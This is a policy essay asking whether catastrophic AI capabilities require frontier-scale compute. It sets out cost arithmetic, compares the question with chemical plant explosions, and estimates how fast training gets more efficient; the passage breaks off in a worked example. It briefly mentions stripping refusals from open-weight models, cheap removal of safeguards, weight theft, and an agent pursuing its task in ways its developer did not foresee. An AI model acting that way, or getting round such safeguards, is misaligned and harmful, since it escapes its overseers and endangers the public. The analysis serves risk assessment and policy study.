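# Whether catastrophic AI capability requires frontier-scale resources

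## What would it mean for dangerous AI to need frontier-scale resources?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems available at a given time. They include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with software tools. Only a handful of companies build them, because doing so takes enormous computing power. Some of the same abilities could help a person make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. People who study AI policy disagree about how widely those abilities will spread. Some expect them to stay with the few developers who can afford the largest computers. Others think small developers could also build dangerous systems, and compare AI to chemistry, where a runaway reaction endangers people nearby whatever the size of the company running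 it. Much of AI policy depends on which view is right, because a government can closely monitor ten companies but not everyone who rents a server.

*Frontier-scale resources* are the computing power, money and staff that only the few largest AI developers have at a given time. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Others therefore have a great deal of hardware, but whether it is enough depends on what they want to do with it.

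### Making a model and running it

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further using graded tasks, examples of good answers and people's ratings. Post-training takes less computing power, and developers also use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

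Fine-tuning is further training, usually small and cheap, that changes how an existing model behaves. Anyone who has the model's parameters can do it. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it also takes a little computing power for every token the model reads or writes.

Much therefore depends on who holds the parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines, and outsiders send it questions. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and alter it without permission. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) groups the people who might use such a model by their skill and resources. Ordinary users run it unmodified, perhaps with published tricks for bypassing its safeguards. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single server. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build software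 agents around it, and a few well-resourced actors have computing power and expertise comparable to the original developer's. But once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, ordinary users can download that version.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual yardstick is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. A rule of thumb gives a good approximation:

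C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, traces the rule to work at OpenAI in 2020. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token (one multiplication and one addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule can also be used to estimate the number of tokens from the compute and the number of parameters. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

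Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing component selects a few blocks of parameters for each token and leaves the rest idle. For these models N is the number of active parameters, and *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that the estimate then stays close to a more exact count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. It needs only as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model, but it has to keep all 47 billion parameters in memory because the next token may use any of them. At two bytes per parameter that takes 94 gigabytes, more than most home computers have, so memory is often a tighter limit than speed for people running models at home.

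Converting FLOP into money requires a chip's speed, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and its price per hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a data-centre chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 15 to 35% of which goes to useful work in pre-training, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table below uses the middle of those ranges. Its last column is based on a comparison by Transformer, an AI news site, which equated 10²⁷ FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years. This implies a laptop speed of about a trillion operations per second.

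| Task | FLOP | Cost of rented chips | Time on one laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about $1.3 billion | 16 million years |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about $96 million | 1.2 million years |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | about $1 | under 6 days |
| Writing 1,000 tokens with Mixtral 8x7B | 2.6 × 10¹³ | far below one cent | 26 seconds |

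xAI's Grok 4 tops the table because Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers now disclose little about their newest models, so the biggest runs of 2026 may well have passed 10²⁷ FLOP.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The laptop column doesn't account for memory, and a company that owns its chips may pay less than the rental price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Serious fine-tuning also costs more than a dollar. The same report cites about $10,000 for a run that gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 much of a stronger model's reasoning skill. Even so, the largest training run in the table takes about a billion times as much arithmetic as the small fine-tuning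 run.

### What counts as catastrophic

An AI capability is catastrophic if it could be decisive in causing mass death or the breakdown of vital services such as power, water or hospitals. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests quantifying the harm as thousands of deaths or damage equivalent to billions of dollars. Its examples include helping a non-expert develop or use a chemical or biological weapon, and hacking skill that could disable critical infrastructure at scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds both concerns in developers' own policies, along with autonomous self-replication and the automation of AI research.

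The dollar figure needs some care because many small harms can add up to a large total. Online fraud costs its victims billions of dollars a year, and AI helps some of the fraudsters, but that total comes from many separate thefts. Banks and police can learn from one theft before the next, and taking away any single fraudster's model would hardly change the sum. A pandemic or a coordinated attack on a power grid can do its damage in one event, and one group with the right ability might be enough to cause it. Harm like fraud can be very serious, but it is little evidence of whether a small actor could cause a disaster.

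The word "decisive" matters too, because a model that only repeats what a library holds adds little. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers set up, most of their safety frameworks share one core test for biology. The test is whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources open to them. Once one sufficiently dangerous model is free to download, a second model of equal skill adds almost nothing by this measure, although the danger remains.

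### Five steps from capability to harm

The claim that dangerous AI requires frontier-scale resources is ambiguous unless we say what the resources are for. Someone must first develop the dangerous capability. Others may then reproduce it by training their own model, or obtain a copy of a model that already has it. Whoever has the model must then run it and use its output to cause harm.

Developing a capability first is expensive partly because nobody knows in advance what will work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company that wants to reproduce the result can in principle skip much of the search, because it can learn what worked from published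 papers, rumours and the model's own behaviour. It can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of the stronger one. If followers save money in these ways, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. The share was about 23% at the Chinese company MiniMax, as expected, but only 12% at Z.ai, which is also Chinese. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter, which seems right.

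Obtaining a copy of a trained model can take far fewer resources than training one. By the rough prices above, training Llama 3.1 405B took computing power worth about $96 million. Its parameters, at two bytes each, fill 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk and takes about two hours to download over a fast home connection. Meta provides them for free. Running the model costs more than downloading it but less than training it. If the user compresses the parameters to one byte each, the model fits on a server with eight data-centre chips, which rents for $12 to $24 an hour at Denain and Wu's prices. Llama 3.1 405B is far from the strongest model now, and is used here only to illustrate the relative resources needed. If a developer does not publish a model's parameters, an outsider can still use the model through the developer's service, under whatever safeguards apply there, or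 try to steal the parameters.

The computing power needed to run a model depends on the job. Writing a single set of instructions takes seconds of chip time, while running thousands of copies for weeks could need a data centre. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each answer takes more computing power. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that, for now, the risk of misuse of frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

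Turning an AI's output into harm may require things that computing power cannot supply. A would-be poisoner needs precursor chemicals, equipment and manual skill. Someone attacking computers over the internet needs far fewer physical resources, but still needs a vulnerable target and usually some patience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to determine how much material barriers still hold back people who seek biological or chemical weapons. The scarce resource at this last step could still be a laboratory or a trained biologist, a possibility both camps tend to neglect. If so, chip prices and download times would be poor measures of the risk.

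### The two positions

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model that combines the strongest points of both sides. In it, an AI model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Under these assumptions, the biggest spenders reach a new capability first, followed by other companies and eventually individuals, by which time the biggest spenders have more capable models.

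The belief that dangerous AI requires frontier-scale resources can be called the concentration view. Its careful supporters argue that the most severe dangers need very high performance, so they will appear first in a few companies, which can test for them and warn others. This argument doesn't require old abilities to stay expensive. Supporters also argue that by the time a weaker actor has the same ability, defenders have better models and far more computing power to run them. For example, a leading company's model can find a software vulnerability, and the vendor can fix it, before anyone with a weaker model finds it. The cost of training frontier models has also kept rising. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. On this view, it makes sense to supervise a few large developers,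 perhaps through rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute.

The diffusion view fits the comparison to chemistry. Its supporters think the danger of a capability doesn't depend on how capable other models are. A pathogen is no less lethal because a better model exists elsewhere, and Pilz and colleagues themselves doubt that even a very capable protein model would easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker one. If so, the access effect only determines when more actors gain a dangerous capability. Copying could make that happen much sooner, since a single open release or theft gives others the full capability at once, and nobody can recall parameters after release. Some dangerous abilities may also come from small, specialised models that never needed a frontier budget.

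Both views can accept that large developers will reach dangerous capabilities first. They disagree about how long others will take to catch up and whether defenders can use that time. What counts as frontier scale also changes. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and by about mid-2025 it had found 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably used at least 10²⁵. A capability that needs frontier-scale resources in one year may need only a mid-sized company's budget two or three years later, so the concentration view depends on defenders making good use of the time between.

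The case that dangerous AI needs frontier-scale resources would be clearly stronger if open-weight models trailed by years on dangerous tasks in particular, or if imitation copied a leading model's style but not its hardest skills. It would also be stronger if serious attacks needed thousands of copies of a model at once, or if defenders regularly fixed weaknesses before the ability to exploit them spread. The diffusion view would gain support from downloadable models that pass tests for catastrophic capability within months of the leading models, and from safeguards that a single developer can remove for a few dollars. The strongest support would come from a grave incident in which the attackers had little computing power.

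The absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe so far is weak evidence that only the leading companies have the dangerous abilities. It is equally consistent with those abilities having already spread, if laboratory work still stops people from using them or nobody competent has tried.

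## In the chemical industry, does danger depend on the size of the firm?

The diffusion view uses an idea from chemistry, that a dangerous process is dangerous whoever runs it. T2 Laboratories, a company in Jacksonville, Florida, had 12 employees when its reactor exploded on 19 December 2007 and killed four people. The blast was one of the most energetic that federal investigators had studied, according to *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The CSB is an independent agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot issue rules or fines.

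### How T2's reactor exploded

A chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 in 1996 to blend solvents, and later decided to make MCMT, an additive that raises the octane rating of gasoline. Both had degrees and industry experience, but neither had worked with reactive processes. The chemist took the recipe from old patents, which describe how to make a compound but rarely what can go wrong, and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. The company was short of money, so it bought a used 9,300-litre reactor and had it refurbished.

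In the first step of the recipe, molten sodium reacts with an organic liquid in a solvent called diglyme. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the mixture gets hotter. If the cooling can't remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it, the temperature climbs out of control in what chemists call a runaway reaction. The chemist saw no sign of one in the laboratory. The mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through the vessel's surface, so a small batch loses heat more easily. The production reactor had about 9,300 times the volume of the glass one. If the two had the same shape, the larger reactor had only about 1/21 as much surface per litre.

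In full-scale production, three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and one of them ran out of control. T2 adjusted the recipe and added cooling to the first step, then increased its batch size by a third in 2005. One of its design consultants had pointed out the need for a formal hazard study, but the Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

On the day of the explosion T2 was making its 175th batch. The operator began heating the mixture at about 11 a.m., and the sodium melted at 99°C. The operator probably turned off the heating at about 149°C and started the cooling at about 182°C, as the procedure required, but the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 p.m. the operator had a colleague phone the owners, who were off site. The engineer came back, went to look at the reactor, told a worker to expect a fire and motioned people away, then returned to the control room, 15 metres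 from the reactor. The reactor burst at 1:33 p.m. Investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, and listed six faults, such as a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, any one of which could have produced it. The cooling system used city water and had no immediate backup, and T2 replaced the system's parts only after they broke.

Investigators later heated the same ingredients in sealed 116-millilitre test cells that lose very little heat. Above about 199°C, the sodium and the solvent began a second, more violent reaction. The temperature rose by as much as 1,300°C a minute, and the cells burst. T2 normally ran this step at about 177°C, and the chemist's laboratory tests had stopped at 193°C. An emergency vent that opened at 75 pounds per square inch (psi) would probably have released the pressure before the second reaction started. T2's vent opened at 400 psi, and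 the engineer had sized it for normal operation.

The explosion was equivalent to about 640 kilograms of TNT. It killed the engineer, the operator and two other workers, and injured 32 people, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses. It damaged windows half a kilometre away and threw debris up to 1.6 kilometres. It also destroyed a trucking company's office trailer 76 metres from the reactor, and could have killed more people if the staff there had not left early for the holidays.

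The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the owners were probably unaware of the second reaction. They could have learned of it from a 1960 patent, which suggested that sodium and diglyme react at slightly above T2's operating temperature. But little in a chemical engineer's training would have prompted them to look. In a 2006 survey of 180 chemical engineering departments at American universities, only 11% required students to learn about process safety.

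### Lists and threshold quantities

Two federal agencies regulate plants like T2's. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public and the environment. Each has a rule that makes companies analyse what could go wrong in a hazardous process and plan for it. Both rules apply only to certain substances, and generally only above a threshold quantity.

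T2 destroyed its own site and damaged its neighbours' buildings, but neither OSHA's rule nor EPA's covered it. OSHA's rule applies to any process with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms) of flammable liquid or gas in one place, and to listed chemicals above their individual thresholds. T2 used none of the listed chemicals. OSHA tested the mixture from the first step and found that it wasn't a flammable liquid under the rule either, because the definition depends on whether the vapour can ignite below 38°C. EPA's rule lists 77 toxic chemicals, 63 flammable ones and some explosives, and T2 used none of them.

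EPA's rule covered parts of a caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, because of the ammonia stored there, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026). In 2007 the plant cut its ammonia stock below the threshold, so the rule no longer applied. The plant continued to heat sugar in closed vessels, a process neither rule covered, and in 2024 one of those vessels exploded.

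The gap was known before T2 made its first full-scale batch. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) identified 167 serious accidents with uncontrolled reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither agency's process safety rule covered.

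OSHA had taken its reactive chemicals from a 1975 set of ratings for firefighters, which covered only 325 substances. It listed those with the two highest ratings for instability. Yet only about 10% of the accidents involved chemicals with those ratings, while about 60% involved chemicals that had no rating or the lowest one. The ratings describe how a substance behaves by itself or with water, but whether a reaction runs out of control also depends on the temperature, the pressure, the amount and whatever else is in the vessel. A list of substances cannot easily capture the conditions that let even sugar burst a steel reactor. EPA left reactivity out of its list because it lacked the technical information to set criteria.

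The 2002 figures show that many processes capable of killing people were not on the lists. However, the Board drew the figures from incomplete records and described them as only a sample. The share of accidents outside the rules also cannot be used to measure how well the rules work, because that would require knowing how much of the industry's activity they cover.

Later accidents followed the same pattern. At a factory in Waukegan, Illinois, in 2019, an operator pumped the wrong chemical into a mixing tank from a drum that differed from the right one only in a small label and the caps. The mixture gave off hydrogen, which ignited and killed four workers. The building had no hydrogen detector, and the chemicals were on neither agency's list, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021).

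In December 2020 Optima Belle, a contract manufacturer in West Virginia, was drying a chlorine compound for another company, Clearon. This compound, too, was outside both rules. The two companies had gone straight to a full-scale batch of more than 8,000 pounds without trying the new method in a laboratory or pilot plant. They expected the compound to decompose only above 240°C unless water or another contaminant got in, but a runaway decomposition had begun by the time the dryer reached 83°C. The dryer exploded and killed one worker. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) puts part of the blame on Clearon, which had relevant data but did not pass on enough of it.

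EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* reports that after the 2002 study OSHA's head, John Henshaw, planned instead to offer companies guidance and rely on the general duty clause, which legally requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. A broad duty can cover a hazard that no regulator thought to list. But it works poorly when the company hasn't recognised the hazard either, and agencies have tended to invoke it only after accidents. In the Louisville case, Kentucky's regulator imposed $7,000 in penalties under the state's equivalent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counts 15 further accidents and 31 deaths since 2002 involving reactive chemicals outside both rules, including the accident at T2. It has again asked both agencies to widen their rules. Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026) calls that unlikely,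 given cuts to the agencies' funding and enforcement.

### A large owner

The Louisville plant belonged to Givaudan, a Swiss maker of food and beauty ingredients with facilities on six continents. On 12 November 2024, a vent valve on one of the plant's reactors stuck shut during a routine batch. Heat and pressure built up, and the sugar syrup inside began to decompose faster, giving off carbon dioxide and more heat. The emergency vent opened as designed, but it needed to be four times larger to save the reactor. The pressure reached 237 psi in a vessel rated for 75. The blast brought down the control room, killing two employees, and seriously injured three others. The reactor's 900-kilogram shell landed against a house 75 metres away.

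Unlike T2, this plant once had some of the knowledge it needed. In 2003, a vessel there exploded and killed a worker. EPA's rule applied to the plant at the time, but the company had not done the required hazard review. EPA's enforcement action then led the company to test the ingredients of one product in 2012. The tests showed a dangerous rise in heat and pressure, and the company fitted larger emergency vents to the two reactors that made that product. It didn't test its other recipes, and it kept poor records of why it had changed the vents. When it installed another reactor in 2021, the designers copied the vent size from an older reactor that still had a small vent.

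Givaudan bought the company later that year and had owned it for almost three years when the reactor exploded. Givaudan could surely have afforded a few laboratory tests. The case is good evidence that a large owner doesn't automatically spend money where the danger is. It is weaker evidence that large companies are as accident-prone as small ones, because Givaudan acquired the faulty design with the plant, which had about 55 employees.

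### How far the hazard lies in the chemistry

The claim that the hazard lies in the chemistry is right about whether a reaction can run away. Sodium and diglyme will react violently in any reactor that lets them get hot enough, whether the owner has 12 employees or 12,000. T2's test batches show that the size of the vessel matters, not the size of the firm.

The claim does not hold for the number of possible deaths. T2's explosion killed four people in an area zoned for heavy industry. In Bhopal, India, in 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic methyl isocyanate escaped over a crowded city and killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short time, according to figures cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

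The death toll depends on how much material there is, how it spreads and who lives nearby. The pressure from T2's blast fell from 10 psi at 34 metres to 0.25 psi at 475 metres, while a toxic cloud can drift much further. More than 17,500 people live within about a mile of the Louisville plant, so a poisonous release there could have been far worse than the explosion. Larger firms can generally afford to store more, so size indirectly affects the worst case. Threshold quantities are therefore a fair guide to how far a known hazard could reach, though they don't reliably show whether a process is hazardous at all.

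It is harder to say whether small operators know less. T2's history suggests that they do, and one large manufacturer, which kept a database of more than 60,000 tests, told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that small sites generally have little or no ability to test for reactive hazards. But a small contract manufacturer that investigators visited applied the federal rules voluntarily, even to processes below the thresholds. The Board wanted to compare small and large companies but couldn't. Its survey covered nine firms that had volunteered and were probably among the more careful in the industry.

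### What carries over to AI

One testable claim that the chemical cases suggest is that an AI developer's size is a poor proxy for the hazard of its models. If so, some small developers' models should do as well on tests for catastrophic capability as some of the largest developers' models. If scores instead rise closely with developers' budgets, the comparison with T2 is misleading on the point that matters most for policy.

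Another claim is that lists miss new hazards, because regulators can only list what they already know to look for. The nearest AI counterpart to a threshold quantity is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. If the claim holds for AI, some models below any such threshold will turn out to have dangerous abilities. The claim would be wrong if years of testing found almost no such models.

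Small AI developers may also know less about the dangers of what they build. Comparing how often and how well small and large developers test their models before release could check this. The chemical evidence gives only modest reason to expect a difference. A small developer that starts from someone else's model could, like Optima Belle, be relying on whatever hazard information came with the product.

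The comparison fails in several ways, most obviously because software, unlike chemicals, can be copied. A second T2 explosion would have required another reactor and another load of sodium. A model can be on thousands of computers within a day of its release, and the people at risk may live far from its developer. This favours the diffusion view, because a small developer's product could do harm on a scale that a small chemical plant could not. However, software repairs can spread just as widely, so copying also helps defenders.

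The T2 explosion was an accident, whereas the misuse of AI is deliberate. Chemical safety can rely heavily on teaching people about hazards. More than 90% of the accidents in the 2002 study involved hazards already described in public literature, so better-informed companies might have prevented many of them. Someone planning an attack, however, may find a detailed description of a model's dangerous abilities useful. An attacker can also pick the day when the trailer is full. But few people want to commit mass murder, whereas an accident takes only carelessness, which is common. T2 is a closer parallel to unintended harm from AI, such as when a software agent pursues its task in a way its developer did not foresee.

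The strongest support for the concentration view is that AI ability grows with scale. A large AI developer can usually get a more capable model by spending more on training compute, whereas a large chemical company gets no more energy out of a kilogram of sodium than a small one does. Training compute is therefore more like the volume of T2's reactor than the number of its employees. T2's recipe seemed safe in one litre but was lethal in 9,300, and some dangerous AI abilities may likewise appear only in large training runs. But T2 was a small firm that got its large reactor by buying it second-hand. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has also been falling, whereas the temperature at which sodium attacks diglyme stays the same.

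## Is falling training cost bringing dangerous capabilities within reach of small developers?

Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. The cost fell because chips became cheaper and researchers found methods that reached the same accuracy with less computation. If the cost of training a model with a dangerous ability falls at a similar pace, a small company could, in a few years, afford to train a model with an ability that only the largest developers can afford today. The timing depends mostly on how fast training methods improve.

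### How researchers measure better methods

A compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods reduce the training compute needed for the same performance. If a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 2 × 10²⁴ this year, the gain is fivefold. Better methods include changes to a model's design, cleaner data and more efficient ways of adjusting the parameters.

Developers don't retrain their old models to find out how much they would now save, so researchers have to work from published test scores. The trouble is that tests wear out. A test that separated the best models of 2021 is too easy for those of 2025, and many tests from 2025 would have given every 2021 model a score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. They used 1,324 scores, and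 assumed that each score depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, and s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still appear on the same scale, because other models have scores on both benchmarks.

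The next step separates better methods from bigger training runs:

capability = k × ln C + b

Ho and colleagues model capability as k ln C + b, where C is training compute, k is the benefit of using more of it, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in one family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which allows ln C to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year with no loss of capability. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

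Epoch AI, where several of these researchers work, sums up the result as about six times less training compute each year, but the uncertainty is wide. With k from the LLaMA family alone, the gain is 5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2× to 10×. LLaMA 2 gives 4× and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range across the three families runs from 1× (no gain) to 50×. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much, and they trust it less. Epoch AI's older rule of thumb is a gain of about 3× a year for pre-training, and more if post-training is included. A gain of 3× to 6× a year seems a reasonable reading of these estimates, though the true figure could plausibly lie outside that range.

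The benchmarks behind these estimates lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a single capability score can't show whether skills relevant to catastrophic risk, such as planning laboratory work, are getting cheaper to develop at the same rate. Some of the recent saving may also come from models that reason at length before they answer, which moves part of the cost from training to use.

### From arithmetic to dollars

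If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln g years. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. Pilz and colleagues report that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or about 1.4× a year. At that rate, the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of 1.4g each year. The last column of the table applies this rate to a training run that costs $100 million today, roughly the price of renting enough chips to train Llama 3.1 405B.

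| Compute-efficiency gain per year | Years until the compute needed falls tenfold | Years until a $100 million run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (lowest estimate) | never | 13.7 |
| 2× | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 5× | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 50× (highest estimate) | 0.6 | 1.1 |

For any gain between 2× and 10×, a small company can afford a training run within two to five years of the time when only a large company could. Governments have more than a decade only under the lowest estimate.

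DeepSeek-V3 is an example of falling training cost. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that its training took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which used better chips and performed about as well or worse. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run would cost about $4 million to $8 million. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but Epoch AI regarded the saving as part of a long trend.

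A few million dollars is still a lot for a small group, and it covers only the final training run. Even a newcomer that copies a published recipe probably needs data, some experiments of its own, and people who know how to keep thousands of chips working together. The table's dollar figures are therefore too low for anyone starting from nothing.

### Why small developers gain less than the headline rate

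Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they lacked the data to check. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that the proportion varies with scale. They started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions produced the gain.

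The researchers first took a small modern language model, swapped its components one at a time for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

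Next they compared two designs at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one token after another. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, processes tokens in parallel during training. The Transformer's prediction error fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, implies a 352-fold saving in compute.

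They found one other change whose benefit grows with scale, a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data, which accounts for a further 3.7×. The other changes they counted together contribute 2.6×. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same years may be only about 20×, less than the gain from cheaper chips.

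Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed to train one model from 10²¹ to 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of 10, and another from 10²⁵ to 10²³, a factor of 100. A small developer with 10²⁰ FLOP can now build the first model, and a large developer with 10²³ can build the second. The large developer has gained ten times as much. Researchers usually measure progress on leading models, so the headline rate overstates what small developers gain from their own budgets.

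Gundlach and colleagues stress that larger developers gain more, and the example supports this. But in the same example, a model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $25 million of rented chips, now takes 10²³, or about $250,000, and a newcomer who wants that particular ability gets the full hundredfold saving. Scale-dependent progress therefore widens the gap between rich and poor developers while sharply cutting the price of whatever was recently at the frontier. For a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level, that price matters more than how far poor developers trail rich ones.

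How much this matters for small developers also depends on their budgets. At the prices used earlier for training runs, 10¹⁶ FLOP costs about three cents and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP about $33,000. A start-up with a million dollars to spend on training can therefore work well above the scale at which these inventions help. The finding suggests that hobbyists and students will miss out, but it is much weaker evidence that companies of modest size will, unless the next important invention helps only in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, which could happen.

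The experiments have serious limits. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, so applying their trend to 2023 scale means extrapolating far beyond what they tested. Their total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, perhaps because they tested no improvements in data. They included inventions only up to 2023, which leaves out training for long reasoning. One estimate they cite found that training equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

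Their results also give a reason not to project past rates into the future. Modern mixture-of-experts models seem to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM as developers make them larger, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. Much of what looks like a series of new inventions may be the benefit of one old invention, the Transformer, increasing as training budgets grow. If so, the table above may overstate how quickly costs will keep falling.

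Sanderson and colleagues similarly call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, until the model is large. They classify the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent. The compute-independent group includes better ways to encode word order and to keep the numbers inside a model within a stable range. In tests on small language models of two sizes, the compute-independent advances together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

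A 3.5× saving is substantial, but it is the combined effect of several inventions over several years. This supports Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that restricting access to chips would slow progress without stopping it. It also suggests that a developer limited to very small training runs would fall steadily further behind.

### What rich and poor developers each get

An example with invented numbers illustrates Pilz and colleagues' two effects. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points each time its developer's effective spending grows tenfold, and the cost of reaching any given score falls tenfold each year. A rich developer spends $1 billion on training every year, and a poor one spends $1 million. A dangerous ability appears at a score of 100.

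| Year | Rich developer's score | Poor developer's score | Cost of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | $10 billion |
| 1 | 100 | 70 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 110 | 80 | $100 million |
| 3 | 120 | 90 | $10 million |
| 4 | 130 | 100 | $1 million |

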